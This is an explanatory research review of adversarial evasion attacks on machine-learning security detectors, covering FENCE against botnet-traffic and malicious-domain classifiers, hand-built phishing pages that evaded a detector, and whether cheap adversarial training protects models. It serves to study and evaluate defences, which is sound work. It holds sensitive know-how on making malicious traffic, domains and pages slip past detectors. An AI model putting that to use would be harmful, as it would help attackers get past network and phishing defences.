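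Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real object can evade the model only if a valid feature vector does. They also prove that such a vector guarantees that a real object can evade the model if the attacker knows how to produce every allowed feature change without side effects. Traffic and web pages rarely meet this condition, but a simple application form comes close because an applicant can change each answer separately.

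The first result is useful to a defender. Zaro's exact search proved that nearly all the attack flows tested had no evading version within the budget, so no real version of those flows within the budget could evade the model either. This reasoning fails if the evaluator imposed a rule that real traffic can break, because the search would then leave out traffic that could exist.

### The features and relations in CTU-13

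CTU-13 contains 13 scenarios of university network traffic with known botnet infections. Chernikova and Oprea used the three scenarios that contain the Neris botnet, training on two and testing on the third. Each record summarizes the traffic of one internal address over one minute.

The features describe 17 common ports, plus a category for all the others. For each port, they give the total, minimum and maximum of the bytes, packets and connection durations, and the numbers of TCP and UDP connections (the two main ways of sending data). Incoming and outgoing traffic have separate features. The attacker can change the 432 features that describe sent traffic, out of 756 in total. Chernikova and Oprea count 17 groups of features, but 756 divides evenly by 18 and not by 17, so the "other" category is probably an eighteenth group of 42.

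The 360 relations that Simonetto and colleagues wrote for these features, described earlier, are mostly inequalities between such statistics.

### How FENCE keeps a traffic record consistent

FENCE, the attack by Chernikova and Oprea, groups features that must change together into families. In CTU-13, all the features of one port form a family, and its representative feature is the number of packets sent. The attack works as follows:

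1. Compute the gradient for every mutable feature and choose the feature with the largest one.
2. If that feature belongs to a family, change the family's representative feature first, then recalculate the others.
3. If the record is now too far from the original, halve the change and try again.
4. If the feature belongs to no family, take an ordinary gradient step and bring the record back within the distance limit.
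5. Stop if the model now classifies the record as benign. Otherwise, set the chosen feature aside and repeat.

For botnet traffic, the attack can only add connections. Suppose a computer made three connections on a port, with 4, 10 and 16 packets, and the attack adds two connections of 20 packets each:

| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 3 | 5 |
| Total packets | 30 | 70 |
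| Fewest packets in a connection | 4 | 4 |
| Most packets in a connection | 16 | 20 |

The 40 new packets can hold at most 60,000 bytes, so FENCE keeps the increase in total bytes below that. It also keeps durations within a range seen in the training data. Because every change corresponds to added connections, the attack can convert the altered record back into log entries. FENCE could not produce the impossible record with two connections and a total of 700 bytes.

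Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues later checked FENCE's output against the relations that Simonetto and colleagues had written independently (*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, 2023). All of FENCE's records satisfied these relations, and none of PGD's did.

### What FENCE achieved

Chernikova and Oprea used FENCE to attack a neural network that had correctly classified 397 of 407 botnet records. The attack succeeded on 99% of them at an L2 distance of 16, while two random baselines did poorly. The network's ROC AUC fell from 0.98 without an attack to 0.93 at a distance of 8, 0.77 at 10 and 0.12 at 12. An AUC of 0.12 means the network usually rated altered botnet traffic as safer than harmless traffic.

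A second network, which classified single connections instead of one-minute summaries, was weaker to begin with. FENCE evaded it every time at a distance of 2, while a baseline that chose both the features and the size of the changes at random evaded it 73% of the time.

At a distance limit of 8, the average change had a length of 7.66, which is larger than the median training record's length of 4.52. The researchers call the changes stealthy partly because 7.66 is small compared with the average record's length of 38.12, but a few very large records pull that average up.

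The paper also assumes that the receiving computer, which the attacker controls, never replies. TCP ordinarily requires a reply before any data flows, so one-sided connections might look odd to an analyst, or a firewall might block them. The paper reports log entries for the added connections, but no test in which anyone sent the traffic.

The second application was a detector of malicious web domains at a company with more than 100,000 computers. The attacker could change 31 of the detector's 89 features. The table shows the success rates on 412 malicious domains at an L2 distance of 20.

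| Attack | Success |
|---|---|
| FENCE | 98.3% |
| FENCE with a penalty for the size of the change | 79% |
| Baseline: features chosen at random | 91.7% |
| Baseline: features and size of change chosen at random | 57% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ignoring relations | 98% |
| Carlini–Wagner, then recalculating dependent features | 0.5% |

(The paper prints the last figure as 0.005%, but it comes from 2 successes out of 412.)

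Choosing the feature by its gradient added less than 7 points over choosing it at random, so the direction and size of the change mattered more. The last row shows the effect of enforcing relations only at the end. The Carlini–Wagner attack gave one domain 233.56 connections from a single computer, but an average of 59.94 connections per computer. Recalculating the average as 233.56 makes the two values consistent, but the result is still impossible because the number of connections must be whole.

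The evidence that real domains could evade this detector is weaker than the evidence for botnet traffic. Chernikova and Oprea had no raw web traffic for this dataset, so they could not convert the altered records back into traffic. In one example, the domain's registration age rises from 349 to 3,616 days. An attacker would have to wait about nine years to make that change, and they suggest making the feature immutable if the wait is too burdensome.

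They also describe the changes as unnoticeable because these were smaller than the features' standard deviations. But the average change in received bytes was 96,340, which exceeds the standard deviation of 84,148. The average change in sent bytes was more than 140 times the 95th percentile for training domains.

### Building real phishing pages

In CaFA, Ben-Tov and colleagues tried to build the web pages that their altered records described. They took 11 recent phishing pages from PhishTank, a public archive, all of which their neural network detected. For each page, they extracted the ten features, ran several attacks, and tried by hand to change the address and code to match each altered record. They then recorded whether this was possible and whether the model still detected the page.

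CaFA got up to about 55% of the pages (6 of 11) past the detector while preserving their appearance. Ordinary PGD did much worse, as did PGD combined with clauses learned by Valiant's algorithm. Restricting each feature to its proper type alone made some attacks practical, because a page's address can't have a fractional number of characters. Limiting the number of changed features helped further, since each extra change can disturb another feature.

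The mined denial constraints didn't help, probably because they captured coarse facts, such as that an address can't contain more digits than characters, but missed subtler relations between the shares of different kinds of links. Forcing a record to satisfy the mined constraints could therefore still make it violate a true one.

This tests realism more directly than any valid success rate does, but it covers only 11 pages. A result of 6 out of 11 is compatible with a true rate of about 25% to 80%. The researchers also did the judging themselves, and someone more skilled at writing web pages might have built some that they couldn't. Their detector reads only ten features, so most of a page can change without affecting the score.

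### Whether training on unrealistic examples protects a model

Generating enough realistic examples for training takes a long time. Chernikova and Oprea trained their domain detector on examples generated by FENCE, which cut the attack's success rate to 16.5%, but each of the 11 passes through the data took about seven hours. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore asked whether unrealistic examples, which are faster to generate, could serve the same purpose.

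They tested this on three tasks. For botnet traffic, the low-compute attack was PGD and the realistic one was FENCE. For text, the low-compute attack misspelled words, while the realistic one, TextFooler, replaced them with synonyms. For malware, the realistic attack, AIMED, altered real Windows programs and ran them in a sandbox to check that they still worked. The table gives the accuracy under the realistic attack.

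| Task | Ordinary training | Trained on cheap examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet: Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet: Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet: Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Text: film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Text: offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Text: news topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

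Training on easily generated adversarial examples protected the botnet detectors completely, the text models partially, and the malware detector hardly at all. The malware result is for PGD examples. Training on MoEvA2 examples, which all satisfied the written constraints, worked no better and left accuracy at 75.8%, so even valid feature vectors did not prepare the detector for altered programs. Using four times as many easily generated examples made no difference for the text models or the malware detector.

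The botnet result has some weaknesses. FENCE is a feature-space attack, so nobody tested these detectors on new traffic. The paper's text gives gains of about 96 points for PGD and 95 for FENCE, which don't match the 100% in its table, although PGD does at least as well as FENCE in both. The Rbot detector had an AUC of 0.64 on ordinary data, close to guessing. A detector like that could reach 100% by flagging nearly everything as botnet traffic, and the paper doesn't report false alarms.

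To explain the differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared how the attacks move a record. They used cosine similarity to measure whether two attacks change it in the same direction, with 1 meaning identical directions and 0 meaning unrelated ones. They also measured "aggressiveness", which is the length of the change divided by the distance to the nearest real record of the target class.

| Task | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, cheap | Aggressiveness, realistic |
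|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 0.88–0.97 | 0.06–0.13 | 0.09–0.54 |
| Text | 0.89–0.92 | 0.78–0.90 | 0.80–0.84 |
| Malware | 0.39 | 0.01–0.02 | 42.26 |

(The text figures cover the reviews and tweets only.)

They conclude that unrealistic examples help when they resemble realistic ones in direction and aggressiveness. This fits the malware result well, since AIMED moved programs in different directions and much further than the unrealistic attacks did. It doesn't explain why text gained less than botnet traffic, because the text attacks were just as similar in direction and closer in aggressiveness. That difference may be because PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the same feature, the bytes sent on one port, whereas the synonym attack reached a wider range of sentences than the misspellings did. The explanation is based on only three tasks, though, so it is more of a hypothesis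 than a tested rule.

In the malware test, the researchers also had to run PGD on a separate neural network because the detector was a random forest. Some of the resulting examples may therefore never have fooled the detector.

*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), an early version of the CAA paper, tests models on credit, phishing and botnet data and concludes that adversarial training on unconstrained examples is enough to make tabular models robust. That seems too strong, since such training raised RLN's robust accuracy on LCLD from 0.1% to 66.1%, but VIME's only from 6.6% to 14.7%. The test also ran CAA's search for only 100 generations, which proved too few on CTU-13. Because CAA also works on feature vectors, the results can't establish whether the models would withstand real objects.

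### When a feature-space test is not enough

A general attack such as MoEvA2 needs only a list of constraints to work in a new domain. An attack on real objects needs someone to design the possible changes, check that the altered object still works, and often build a safe place to run it. The running costs can differ enormously too. These are the average times Dyrmishi and colleagues measured for one example:

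| Task | Cheap attack | Realistic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.15 s | 0.7 s (TextFooler) |
| Botnet | 0.12 s | 0.95 s (FENCE) |
| Malware | 0.002 s (PGD) | 45.3 s (AIMED) |

At these speeds, generating the 1,500 malware examples used for retraining takes about 19 hours with AIMED and three seconds with PGD. MoEvA2 took 36 seconds per malware example, so a feature-space attack isn't always much faster.

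A feature-space test is usually enough to compare two versions of a model or to find features that it relies on too heavily. It is also enough if an exact search proves that no valid evasion exists. But an evaluator needs real objects to claim that someone could evade a deployed system, or that a defence works against real attackers. Training on thousands of altered vectors, for example, did not improve the malware detector.

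Building only a random sample of the successful records is a compromise that takes less work. Suppose a feature-space attack succeeds on 300 of 1,000 phishing pages. The evaluator picks 50 of the 300, tries to build them in an isolated environment, extracts their features again, and finds that 20 work and evade the model. That suggests about 12% of the 1,000 pages could really evade it. The true figure could be higher, because a page that can't match one altered record may be able to match another.

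Checking whether a valid feature vector can exist as real traffic or a real web page requires the original traffic or pages and the code that extracts the features. Public datasets often lack both. The phishing dataset had neither, so Ben-Tov and colleagues had to collect new pages and write their own extraction code. An organization testing its own detector can avoid this problem by storing a sample of the raw traffic or pages alongside the feature table.

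Much of the effort in a domain-specific test goes into designing it. Once Pierazzi and colleagues had built their attack on Android malware detectors, it automatically produced thousands of evasive apps, taking a few minutes each on average.
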